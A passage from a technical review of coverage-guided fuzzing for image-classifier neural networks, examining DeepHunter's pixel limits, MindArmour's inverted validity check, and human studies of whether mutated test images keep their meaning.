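| Dataset | Seeds per network | Inputs per second, single / batched | Failures, single / batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 79.6 / 417.9 | 19,229 / 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100 | 15.2 / 524.0 | 14,562 / 61,527 |
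| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 / 430.7 | 16,890 / 25,274 |

Batching made the fuzzer about 5 times as fast on traffic signs, 34 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and 40 times as fast on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With batching, it generates 400 to 500 inputs a second, close to the speed AFL++'s guide recommends for ordinary programs.

The new tool's speed-up over existing tools is probably smaller than its speed-up over the paper's slower fuzzer. The paper presents that fuzzer as the standard loop behind DeepHunter, but it is the paper's own implementation and runs the network on one image at a time. Xie and colleagues already ran the network on whole batches in 2018. The experiment measures how much batching helps but doesn't establish how much faster the new tool is than DeepHunter.

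The failure counts need even more caution, because nearly every image the fuzzer generated must have counted as a failure. On traffic signs, it generated 417.9 inputs a second for 60 seconds on each of three networks, or about 75,200 inputs in total, and reported 75,208 failures. The same calculation gives a failure rate of about 98% for the other two datasets.

The likely cause is that the new fuzzer puts each failing image back into the pool, whereas AFL and DeepHunter set failures aside. A failing image is then ten times as likely to be chosen as one that only reached new coverage, so the fuzzer spends most of its time altering images that the network already gets wrong. For about half of its mutations, it also calculates which pixel changes are most likely to cause a mistake, instead of choosing changes at random. The number of failures is therefore mostly another measure of speed, and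 a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the fuzzer found.

Larger batches also leave less time for each seed. In separate tests on CIFAR-100, *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* reports that batches of 10 found more failures per seed in 60 seconds than batches of 50, which found more than batches of 99. The largest batches still found the most failures in total. Large batches are therefore better for quickly checking many images, while smaller ones allow a closer search around each image.

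## Image mutations and the rule for keeping their meaning

However fast a fuzzer runs, a changed label is only evidence of a mistake if the mutation kept the image's meaning. Xie and colleagues state this requirement formally. If O(x) is the correct label for an image x, and x′ is a mutant of x, then

O(x′) = O(x)

This is an example of a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about what should happen to the right answer when the input is changed in a known way. DeepHunter can't check the relation itself, because O stands for a person's judgement. Instead, it uses a small set of image changes and limits how much they can alter the image, which is meant to make the relation hold.

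### The eight transformations

Four of DeepHunter's mutations change pixel values: contrast, brightness, blur and noise. A contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor, which widens or narrows the gap between light and dark. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and noise changes pixels by random amounts.

The other four are translation, scaling, shearing and rotation. These are *affine* transformations, which move the contents of the picture according to a simple formula. A point at position (x, y) moves to (x′, y′), where

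x′ = ax + by + c
y′ = dx + ey + f

Translation shifts the image by c and f without changing its shape. Scaling uses a and e to stretch or shrink it. Shearing uses b or d to slant it. Rotation by an angle θ sets a and e to cos θ, b to −sin θ and d to sin θ.

DeepHunter may apply any number of pixel changes to an image but at most one affine change. Xie and colleagues chose this limit because, in their experience, repeated affine changes tend to produce invalid images. For example, nine rotations of 20 degrees would turn a 6 into a 9.

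### The rule for rejecting mutants

*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* sets out how DeepHunter makes each mutant:

1. If the seed hasn't yet had an affine change, DeepHunter picks any of the eight transformations at random. Otherwise it picks one of the four pixel changes.
2. It chooses the settings, such as an angle or an amount of brightness, and applies the transformation.
3. It compares the result with a *reference image*, which is the original seed to begin with, and rejects the mutant if the two differ too much.
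4. After an affine change, it resets the reference image to a transformed one, so that it compares later versions of a rotated digit with a rotated digit.

The reference image stops small changes from adding up. Suppose DeepHunter compared each mutant only with the version just before it, and allowed each step to brighten the picture by up to 50 levels out of 255. After five steps the background could be 250 levels brighter and the digit almost invisible, although every step had passed. With the original as the reference, DeepHunter would reject the second step.

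Step 4 is necessary because a rotated digit overlaps poorly with an upright one. If DeepHunter kept the upright digit as its reference, later mutants would fail the comparison even if their pixel changes were tiny.

To decide what counts as too different, DeepHunter uses two measurements. *L0* is the number of pixel values that changed, and *L-infinity* (L∞) is the largest change to any one of them. The preprint's Equation 1 combines them:

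```
if L0 < α × (number of pixels):   L∞ may be anything up to 255
otherwise:                        L∞ must be below β × 255
```

α and β are fractions between 0 and 1. The preprint gives no values for them. MindArmour, a security toolkit for Huawei's deep learning library MindSpore, includes a fuzzer modelled on DeepHunter. The fuzzer's code, in MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码*, uses 0.02 for the share of pixels and 0.2 for the size of the change.

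In a digit image of 784 pixels, 2% of the pixels is 15.68, so a mutation may change up to 15 pixels to any value. If it changes 16 or more, up to all 784, each must change by less than 51 levels.

Both allowances make intuitive sense. A few stray pixels look like dust on a scanner, and a modest change everywhere looks like different lighting.

### Testing the rule on a digit

The table applies Equation 1 with these values to five changes to a white digit on a black background. The examples are invented, and the last column is a guess at what most people would see.

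| Change | Pixels changed | Largest change | Equation 1 | Same digit to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the lower gap of a 5 with a white stroke 5 pixels tall and 3 wide | 15 | 255 | Allowed | Probably not: it looks like a 6 |
| Add 16 scattered white dots | 16 | 255 | Rejected | Yes |
| Brighten the image by 50 | Up to 784 | 50 | Allowed | Yes |
| Brighten the image by 60 | Up to 784 | 60 | Rejected | Yes |
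| Move a 1, drawn as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel | 40 | 255 | Rejected | Yes |

The rule allows the forged 6 because it limits how many pixels change, not where they are. Fifteen changed pixels are harmless when scattered but can form a pen stroke when side by side. Larger images have the same problem. In a photograph 224 pixels square, 2% of the pixels would fill a patch of about 31 by 31, enough to cover a distant traffic light.

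Brightening by 60 levels turns the black background dark grey and leaves the white strokes unchanged, so the digit is still easy to read. The rule rejects the brightened image but would accept random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by up to 50 levels, which would probably look worse. Even a light blur can fail the rule, because averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours takes a white pixel at a sharp edge with black from 255 to 170, a change of 85. Many scanned digits have softer edges, where the change would be smaller.

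Adjusting α and β would change which errors occur but not eliminate them. Lowering α to 0.005 would let only three pixels take any value, which would rule out the forged 6 but also a few more specks of dust. Raising β to 0.3 would allow brightening by 60 levels, along with random noise of up to 76. The preprint acknowledges the trade-off between small and large changes.

One of DeepHunter's own results is a borderline case. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a page of sample outputs, shows a handwritten 3 changing over 14 steps. The network labelled every intermediate version correctly but mislabelled the last, in which dots surround the 3 in a shape that the page compares to a dotted rectangle or a zero. The page presents this as a success for coverage guidance, because random changes would be unlikely to produce such an image.

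Most people would probably still see a 3 inside the dots, but a network that answers "0" here makes a more understandable mistake than one that answers "0" for a clean 3. Such doubtful cases may be uncommon, since Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of DeepHunter's mutants were valid.

### Why affine changes need a different safeguard

Moving a digit by one pixel doesn't change its meaning, but it fails Equation 1 badly. In the table's example, the 20 pixels along one edge of the stroke go from white to black, and the 20 just beyond the other edge go from black to white. Equation 1 compares the brightness at each position, so moving part of the picture counts as a large change in brightness. Rotation, scaling and shearing have the same effect.

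*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* is inconsistent about how it keeps affine changes harmless. Its text relies on "selected parameters", but its printed algorithm also runs the Equation 1 check on every step. Taken literally, that algorithm would reject nearly every useful shift or rotation of a high-contrast digit. The safeguard therefore has to come from limiting the range of angles, distances and other parameters the fuzzer may choose from.

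Testers have to pick these ranges for each task. Rotating a photograph of a flower by any angle usually preserves its meaning, but some rotations change the meaning of a digit. A quarter-turn also changes the instruction on a traffic sign with an arrow pointing right.

MindSpore's MindArmour tutorial, *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing*, gives an example configuration for handwritten digits. It allows shifts of 0.05 in any direction (1.4 pixels, if the figure is a fraction of the image's width), shrinking to 0.9 of the original size, shearing by 0.1 or 0.2, and rotation by 20 or 90 degrees. MindArmour can instead pick random settings within a recommended range.

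Most of these are mild, and 20 degrees is a plausible slant for handwriting. A rotation of 90 degrees is harder to defend because it turns a 1 into a dash, and a network trained on upright digits hasn't been trained to recognize a sideways 4. A wrong answer might matter if the network will be used to read forms that people scan sideways. Otherwise the test is a poor one, and we can't tell from a pixel count which case applies.

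### The limits in TensorFuzz and DLFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz avoids the problem of affine changes because it makes none. Its two image mutations both add white noise, an independent random amount for each pixel. The first only clips each pixel to the range found in the training data. The second also limits the largest change to any pixel (L∞) to a value the user sets.

Without the limit, noise builds up as the fuzzer mutates its own mutants. Random changes partly cancel, so the noise typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is slower than steady brightening. If each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels, the total standard deviation is 50 levels after 25 rounds and 100 after 100 rounds, ignoring clipping. This buildup does no harm in a search for calculations that end in "not a number", but it's a serious problem in a search for wrong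 labels.

Odena and Goodfellow recommend the limited version for finding inputs that still plausibly belong to the seed's class. TensorFuzz measures change from the original seed, so the noise can't build up past the limit. With the limit set just below 51 levels, this rule is the same as the second line of Equation 1. TensorFuzz makes no exception for changes to only a few pixels, so it can't add a bright white stroke to a 5, but it also can't test a network on a blurred or tilted digit.

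DLFuzz makes much smaller changes and chooses them using a gradient rather than at random. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network. DLFuzz then changes the pixels to lower the score of the original label, raise the scores of its closest rivals (four by default) and activate ten chosen neurons. Together, these changes can make the network give a wrong answer even when a person can't see any difference.

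DLFuzz limits the L2 distance, which combines the number of changed pixels with the size of each change:

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Each d is the change to one pixel. The forged 6 has an L2 distance of about 988 from the original 5, while brightening all 784 pixels by 50 gives a distance of 1,400. By this measure, turning the 5 into a 6 is a smaller change than brightening the image, which leaves the digit the same. An L2 limit strict enough to rule out the forged 6 would also rule out brightening the whole image by roughly 40 levels.

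DLFuzz's limit is 0.02. The paper takes the calculation from earlier work and doesn't print the formula, so readers can't convert the figure directly into levels of grey. The limit is clearly meant to be strict, since the paper describes the changes as imperceptible.

DLFuzz uses the limit to decide which mutants to keep as new seeds, but records a failure whenever the label changes, however large the distance. This probably explains why failures on two of the networks that read handwritten digits had average distances of 0.28 and 0.27, more than 13 times the limit. On the three networks that labelled ImageNet photographs, the averages were between 0.010 and 0.017. DLFuzz's developers looked through all 366 failures and found none in which the picture had changed its identity, so the larger distances seem to have done no harm in these tests.

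### The check in MindArmour

MindArmour shows how easily a rule like Equation 1 can go wrong in practice. Version 1.5 of the code, published by MindSpore, and the latest version, as it stood in February 2026, contain the same function for checking mutants. The comment at the top of the function describes Equation 1 correctly. The code below it applies the limits the other way round:

| Pixels changed | Equation 1 | MindArmour's code |
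|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | Any change | Largest change must be below 51 |
| More than 2% | Largest change must be below 51 | Largest change must be below 256 |

When pixel values range from 0 to 255, no pixel can change by 256. The code therefore accepts every mutant that changes more than 2% of the pixels, and rejects only mutants that change very few pixels by a large amount.

Oddly, this is correct on all five changes to a digit described earlier, while Equation 1 is correct on only one. It rejects the forged 6 and accepts the scattered dots, both brightness changes and the shifted 1. But it gets the harmless cases right only because it accepts almost anything, including a mutant that replaces the 5 with a completely different digit or a blank white square.

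The scale of the pixel values can disable the check. A usage example in the latest version of MindSpore creates images with values between 0 and 1. If the mutants stay in that range, no pixel can change by more than 1, so every mutant passes. Swapping the two limits back wouldn't help, because no change on that scale could exceed a limit of 51.

MindArmour also has no reference image. It compares each mutant with the seed it came from, which may itself be a mutant that the fuzzer kept because it increased coverage. Even a correct version of the check would therefore let small changes add up over several rounds, as in the example of repeated brightening.

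The code keeps DeepHunter's limit of one affine change. Each seed carries a marker, and once the fuzzer has applied an affine change to a seed, it uses only pixel changes on that seed's descendants. The same marker applies to MindArmour's three adversarial attacks, which calculate harmful pixel changes from the network's gradient, much as DLFuzz does.

MindArmour had eight ordinary transformations in version 1.5 and has fifteen in the latest version, but it still uses the same ineffective check on the results. The additions include changes of perspective, curved distortions and several kinds of blur and noise.

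MindArmour is a separate implementation, so none of this is evidence against DeepHunter's published results. But it does matter to anyone who uses MindArmour to judge a network. In MindSpore's tutorial, the fuzzer starts with 100 handwritten digits and runs for ten rounds, with up to 20 mutants in each. The network labels only 44.5% of the resulting images correctly. The other 55.5% look like failures, but some may be digits lying on their sides or images changed beyond recognition, which MindArmour's check wouldn't have removed.

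## How often mutated images keep their meaning

DeepHunter uses pixel limits in place of human judgement, so the limits need checking against what people see. Xie and colleagues report in their published abstract that "up to" 98% of mutants were valid, which makes 98% the best of several results, but they give the figure without "up to" in the conference programme. They don't explain in either abstract who judged the images, which dataset the figure comes from, or how many mutants would have been valid without the limits. The limits would achieve very little if, for example, 95% of mutants were valid without them.

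They also don't specify whether the 98% refers to all mutants or only to those the network got wrong. This matters because testers act on the failures, and the two percentages can be far apart.

### Why failing images need their own check

Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 mutants of handwritten digits and 98% of them are valid. Suppose the network mislabels 2% of the valid ones and 90% of the invalid ones. Then:

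real failures = 9,800 × 0.02 = 196
spurious failures = 200 × 0.90 = 180
share of failures that are real = 196 / (196 + 180) ≈ 52%

Only one mutant in fifty is invalid, but almost half of the reported failures are spurious.

These numbers are invented, but a 90% failure rate is plausible for invalid images. If mutation has reduced a digit to noise and the network picks one of the ten labels at random, it will miss the original label nine times out of ten. If mutation has turned a 5 into a clear 6, a good network will label it "6" and the fuzzer will record a failure.

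The result depends heavily on how good the network is. This table keeps everything else the same:

| Valid mutants that the network gets wrong | Real failures | Spurious failures | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 180 | 21% |
| 2% | 196 | 180 | 52% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 84% |

A better network makes fewer real mistakes, so invalid images account for a larger share of the failures that testing finds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention an earlier study of theirs in which failing images were more likely to be invalid when the tool had generated them for a high-quality network than for a low-quality one.

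The share of valid mutants matters just as much. If it fell from 98% to 90% and the network were again wrong on 2% of valid images, testing would produce 180 real failures and 900 spurious ones.

### Unrecognizable, unfamiliar and relabelled images

Researchers have used "invalid" for several different problems. An image may be unrecognizable, so that people can't give it any label that belongs to the task. It may be *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it differs from the kind of images the network learned from. Or it may be perfectly clear but show something else, so that the original label is now wrong. These problems can occur separately:

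| Image | Recognizable? | Like the training images? | Original label still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 on a dark grey background instead of black | Yes | No | Yes |
| A 5 redrawn as a neat 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 5 brightened until the whole image is white | No | No | No |
| A patchwork of photographic textures showing no object | No | Yes, in its details | No |

If one mutated image of a 5 is still readable as a 5 and another looks like a neat 6, only the first is a valid test, because people would still give it the original label. A check that compares images with the training data could reject the first image and accept the second.

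Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it any label from the task, so the neat 6 is valid under their definition. They count separately whether an image kept its original label. They also distinguish validity from realism, because a digitally altered photograph of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognizable as an animal.

### Comparing tests with the training data

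Asking people about every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. A VAE trained on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and usually does worse on anything else. The check works as follows:

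1. Train a VAE on the same images as the network under test.
2. Score each test image by how well the VAE can rebuild it.
3. Find the score that best separates ordinary images of the right kind from images of another kind. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the other kind was clothing from Fashion-MNIST.
4. Treat any test image that scores below this threshold as invalid.

Dola and colleagues applied this check to tests from DLFuzz, DeepXplore and DeepConcolic, which analyses a network mathematically to find images that activate chosen neurons. They tested four networks that read MNIST digits and four that read house numbers from SVHN. On average, the check classified 42% of the tests as invalid.

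Results varied widely around that average. The check rejected more than 90% of the digits that DeepXplore altered by covering part of the image with a small patch, but fewer than 1% of those that DeepXplore altered by changing small squares scattered over the image. The check rejected everything that DeepConcolic produced.

Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a different kind of model that directly calculates an image's probability. The table shows the share of tests that each model classified as invalid.

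| Tests | VAE | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, three of the MNIST networks | 36–46% | 100% |
| DLFuzz, the fourth MNIST network | Under 1% | 100% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN networks | 9–20% | Over 60% |
| DeepConcolic, all networks | 100% | 100% |

On the fourth MNIST network, one model accepted almost all of DLFuzz's tests as valid and the other rejected every one. Yet both models had error rates below 2% when separating ordinary digits from clothing. Telling a digit from a shirt is easy, and success at it is weak evidence of how a model will treat a digit with faint noise. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of invalid tests depends on the model, so the 42% is hard to interpret as a property of the testing tools.

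They also built the check into the search by adding the VAE's score to DeepXplore as an extra goal, which steers the search towards images the VAE can rebuild. Starting from 200 digits for each of the four MNIST networks, this version found 191 failing tests that passed the check, while plain DeepXplore found 36. Averaged over both datasets, the time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

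This is a large improvement if the VAE's assessments are correct. But the same VAE guided the search and assessed the results, so the experiment can't show whether people would have assessed the images the same way.

### What people saw in the failing images

Riccio and Tonella asked people about images that a network had misclassified. They generated the images with five tools, 100 per tool for MNIST and SVHN and 20 per tool for ImageNet photographs. Every digit or house number was supposed to show a 5, and every photograph a pizza.

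Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For a digit, each person chose one of the ten labels or answered that the picture wasn't a handwritten digit. For a photograph, the choices were the expected label, the network's label, another real object or no real object. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about whether it was recognizable. Each survey also included one very easy image to catch people who weren't paying attention.

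DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative network, which produces new images resembling those it learned from. DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline made of curves, moves the points that control the curves and draws the result.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people recognized as belonging to the task. The second is the share of those recognizable images that kept their original label.

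| Tool | MNIST digits | SVHN house numbers | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | Not tested |

All these images had caused failures, so multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of failures that were real. For DLFuzz, it is 99% on MNIST but only 48% on SVHN. For Sinvad, it is 58% on MNIST and about 8% on SVHN. Most of Sinvad's SVHN images still looked like house numbers, but they often no longer showed the original digit, so the network was correct not to predict it.

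Sinvad's results show why recognizability alone is a poor measure of a testing tool. A generative network has learned what all ten digits look like, so changing its internal numbers can gradually turn one digit into another while every image along the way still looks like a digit to people.

DLFuzz's result on SVHN is more surprising, because the tool's changes are supposed to be imperceptible. Its developers found no changed identities among their 366 failures, but they didn't test it on SVHN. A slight change is unlikely to turn a 5 into another digit. More likely, many of the originals were already hard to read. SVHN's images are only 32 pixels square, and some include parts of neighbouring digits. A search for failures may also favour the least legible originals. Riccio and Tonella's surveys didn't measure how often people misread the unaltered house numbers, so we can't tell from their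 results how much of the problem came from the tools and how much from poor originals.

For every tool, the two judges also disagreed more often about SVHN house numbers (24% to 32%) than about MNIST digits (1% to 7%). Leaving out the images they disagreed on probably makes the SVHN tests look clearer than they were.

The ImageNet percentages come from only 20 images per tool. For Sinvad, people agreed on ten of the 20 and recognized six of those ten. The MNIST and SVHN samples are larger but cover only the digit 5, which may be easier or harder to turn into another digit than, say, a 1.

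### How the automatic checks compare with people

Riccio and Tonella ran two automatic checks on the same images: Dola and colleagues' VAE method and SelfOracle, a VAE-based detector originally built for self-driving cars. SelfOracle doesn't need a second dataset of wrong images. It measures how badly the VAE rebuilds ordinary training images and sets the threshold to reject only a chosen fraction of them, here 0.01%.

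They describe the match with people as good, with an average accuracy of 78%. The detailed counts are much less encouraging. This table adds up the results of all five tools on MNIST, for the 478 images on which the two people agreed:

| People's verdict and the check's verdict | Dola and colleagues' method | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizable, accepted | 321 | 399 |
| Recognizable, rejected | 138 | 60 |
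| Unrecognizable, accepted | 19 | 19 |
| Unrecognizable, rejected | 0 | 0 |

The two checks kept all 19 digits that people couldn't read, and every digit they rejected was readable.

Most of these 19 came from DeepXplore, whose lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. A blank image is probably easy for a VAE to rebuild. The faint background noise in DLFuzz's digits didn't bother people at all, but Dola and colleagues' method rejected 59 of the 99 because every background in the training data was pure black.

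On MNIST, accepting every image would have been right about 96% of the time, averaged over the tools, while the two automatic checks averaged 67% and 83%. On SVHN, accepting every image would have been right 81% of the time, while the checks were right 70% and 76% of the time. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image. The 78% average therefore mostly reflects how many of the images were recognizable.

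These results also change how the 42% from Dola and colleagues should be interpreted. Many of the tests that the VAE rejected in 2021 were probably readable digits that looked different from the training data. The two studies used different networks and seed images, however, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Testers still have reasons to filter out unfamiliar images. Dola and colleagues point out that a network that is accurate on its own kind of data may not be accurate on other data, and that developers may abandon a tool if they have to sort through many strange images. They suggest putting a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar images, much as ordinary programs reject malformed input. If a product has such a detector, a failure on an image that the detector would reject does no harm. Without one, a network that reads scanned forms will eventually receive a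 digit on a grey background, and misreading it is a real mistake.

Later researchers have tried to refine these checks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) reviews this work and groups the methods of Dola and colleagues, Berend and colleagues, and several others as "distribution-aware testing". It also covers *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), which argues that checks that only flag outliers ignore how common or rare the remaining images are. The 2022 paper also argues that generative models mainly capture an image's larger features, so they can easily filter out changes to individual pixels. Its method therefore uses a generative model for the features and a separate measure of visual quality for the pixels.

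Even a perfect model of the training data could not detect when a mutation changes an image's correct label. If a mutation turns a 5 into a neat 6, the new image still fits the training data. To detect the change, a check has to compare the new image with its seed to determine whether they show the same thing, which is the intended purpose of pixel limits.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

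Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would make people change their answer. Their method was roughly this:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and search the training images for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations.
2. Find the pixels where the two pictures differ.
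3. To change as few pixels as possible, sort the differing pixels into clusters and copy only some of the clusters onto the original. An 8 might become a 3 once the right parts of its loops are gone.
4. Show the result to several people. The attempt succeeds if more than 70% of them agree on a label other than the original one.

They made 100 images with few changed pixels (a small L0) and 100 with a limit on how much any pixel could change (L-infinity). They made some of the L-infinity images by hand. The table shows how often people changed their answer. The L-infinity limits are fractions of the full range from black to white, with the equivalent out of 255 in brackets.

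| Limit | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few changed pixels | 55% | Not reported |
| Largest change 0.3 (76.5 levels) | 21% | 26% |
| Largest change 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

People never changed their answer on the unaltered digits. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

MindArmour's settings for DeepHunter's Equation 1 are stricter than these limits. They let only 2% of the pixels (15) change freely, so they would reject the new 5. Raising the share to 3% would allow it, and 3% doesn't seem obviously unreasonable.

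These experiments show that such changes exist, but not that a fuzzer would often make them. The search took minutes per image and targeted another digit, whereas DeepHunter applies noise and blur without a target. However, a fuzzer reports only the mutants whose label changed, so even if such changes are rare, they are likely to appear among the failures.

A changed digit can also cause a fuzzer to miss a mistake. If a 3 has become a 5 and the network still outputs "3", the network is wrong, but the fuzzer records a pass because the label hasn't changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same output for 87% of the test digits when no pixel changed by more than 0.4. A fuzzer working within that limit would find few failures and make the network look very reliable. But the network's output also stayed the same after changes that mattered,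 so it matched people's labels for only 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand.

L2 distance is as poor a guide to meaning in photographs as in digits. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image no more by this measure than adding random noise that leaves the bird in place.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that puts any two images with the same label closer together than any two with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, a single limit could separate harmless mutations from harmful ones. But anyone who had it could also label a new image correctly by finding the closest image whose label they already knew. They would then have a perfect classifier, so they would not need to test the flawed one.

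Pixel limits can still reduce the number of bad tests. DLFuzz made the smallest changes of the tools in Riccio and Tonella's study, and people recognized at least 96% of its images on every dataset. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the original seed, which DeepHunter already does for pixel changes by using a reference image. But neither Dola and colleagues nor Riccio and Tonella tested DeepHunter, and their results for other tools vary too much to predict how it would perform.

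The most direct way to measure this would be to show people a random sample of DeepHunter's failures without the original labels. A sample of 200 would usually put the estimated share of real failures within about seven percentage points of the true figure, and it would be much smaller than the 1,080 images Riccio and Tonella had people judge. Including some unaltered seeds would show how many images were unreadable from the start. Including failures from the same transformations without Equation 1 would provide the missing baseline for measuring how much its limits help.

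## What wider mutations gain and cost

Strict limits on mutation keep bad images out of the results, but they can also exclude nearly all the failures. When DeepHunter tested ResNet-20 with neuron coverage, for example, the pool of images stopped growing, and a single change within the limits rarely caused a mistake. Xie and colleagues report zero failures from this 24-hour run, but they give counts in thousands to one decimal place, so there may have been a few dozen.

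Neuron coverage rose only from 7.5% to 10.8% in that run, or by about 85 of the network's 2,570 neurons, which left DeepHunter little basis for keeping new mutants. The other coverage measures led to thousands of failures under the same limits, so only a run with looser limits could show how much the limits affected the result.

A tester can widen a fuzzer's mutations by adding new kinds of change, making the changes stronger, or chaining more of them. All three should produce more failures, but some of the extra ones will be spurious.

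### When widening pays for itself

Take again the invented fuzzer that makes 10,000 mutants, of which 98% are valid. Its network got 2% of the valid mutants and 90% of the invalid ones wrong, so 52% of the reported failures were real. Now suppose that wider mutations lower the valid share to 90%, but also make the valid images harder, so that the network gets 10% of them wrong:

real failures = 9,000 × 0.10 = 900
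spurious failures = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
share of failures that are real = 50%

Wider mutations raise the number of real failures 4.6-fold, from 196 to 900, while the share of reported failures that are real barely changes. Someone checking every reported failure by hand has to look at 1,800 images instead of 376, but the work per real failure is almost the same.

This works only if the wider mutations are much harder for the network. The table keeps the valid share at 90% and varies how many valid images the network gets wrong.

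| Valid mutants that the network gets wrong | Real failures | Spurious failures | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 900 | 17% |
| 5% | 450 | 900 | 33% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 900 | 67% |

When the valid share falls from 98% to 90%, the number of valid mutants per invalid one falls from 49 to 9, a factor of about 5.4. To keep the share of real failures at 52%, the failure rate on valid images has to rise by the same factor, from 2% to about 10.9%. If the valid share fell to 80%, the failure rate would have to reach 24.5%.

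A tester therefore needs to know how often people can still give the mutants their original label and how often the network fails on the mutants that pass this check. Published studies often report only one of these rates.

### Longer chains under the same limits

The most cautious way to widen a fuzzer's range of mutations is to chain more changes without relaxing the pixel limits. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, divide each picture into regions and change the brightness, contrast or blur of each region separately, at several strengths. They leave out rotation and other affine changes, which can make a picture unrecognizable, and keep DeepHunter's pixel limits (its Equation 1).

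One recipe might brighten the first region at strength 2, leave the second unchanged and change the contrast of the third at strength 4. A genetic algorithm keeps 40 recipes at a time, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this for 40 rounds.

Li and colleagues found that changing several regions at once often broke Equation 1. A single region over the L-infinity limit makes the whole image fail. If each region had an 80% chance of staying within the limit, an image with five changed regions would pass only about a third of the time.

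Li and colleagues address this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. It explores sequences of moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Here, each move changes one region of the image. The search goes on to another region only if the image still passes Equation 1 and the last change increased coverage. Because the search is slow, they use it only for some of the recipes that broke the rule.

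They report that their improved search raised coverage by about 12% on VGG16, a large photograph classifier, and by about 40% on small digit networks. Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Equation 1 also has the same blind spots however long the chain is, and changing regions separately could make one of them worse. If a region is small enough to fall under the rule's allowance for a few pixels, the fuzzer is allowed to brighten it by any amount, which is how a white patch turns a 5 into a 6.

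Testers can also find more failures without widening the range of permitted images, by improving how they choose which mutants to mutate further. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) tests systems that combine a neural network with symbolic reasoning, on tasks such as naming a shape in a simple picture. On one model, a guided search had a failure rate of 12.68%, against 1.13% for a random search with the same mutations, validity checks and number of tries. The guided search uses five signals, including how close an image is to changing the network's answer. However, a search that is better at finding failures may also be better at finding invalid images that the checks miss.

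### Weather, blur and sensor noise

*FuzzInsight* drops the pixel limits. Its mutations include fog, rain, spatter, motion blur, zoom blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Effects like these come from research on how well networks cope with common image corruptions. *FuzzInsight* cites one benchmark from that research, published in 2019 by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich and usually called ImageNet-C.

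*FuzzInsight* argues that pixel limits suit adversarial testing, which asks whether a small, deliberately chosen change can fool a network. A simple model of fog shows how quickly such limits rule out a change to the whole picture. Fog of thickness t blends each pixel with white:

new value = (1 − t) × old value + t × 255

At a fog thickness of 0.3, a black pixel rises to 76.5, which is above the limit of 51 in MindArmour's settings for Equation 1. The rule would therefore reject any picture containing some black at this thickness or higher. Most people could still read a large road sign through fog with a thickness of 0.3.

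Strict limits on mutations make a failure easy to trust. If the original image was clear and the network changes its answer after a change nobody can see, the tester doesn't have to argue about whether the new image is still readable. With a wider mutation such as fog, someone has to decide how thick is too thick, and a developer can dismiss any failure near that limit. But a network could pass every test that uses imperceptible changes and still misread a sign in fog, which matters more to the people in the car. I expect most testers of car cameras to need the wider mutations and to accept that some of the failures will be open to dispute.

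*FuzzInsight* certainly finds plenty of failures:

| Dataset | Correctly classified starting images | Failing images | Failing images per starting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 163,327 | 17 |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 261,509 | 11 |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 190,984 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 923,289 | 125 |

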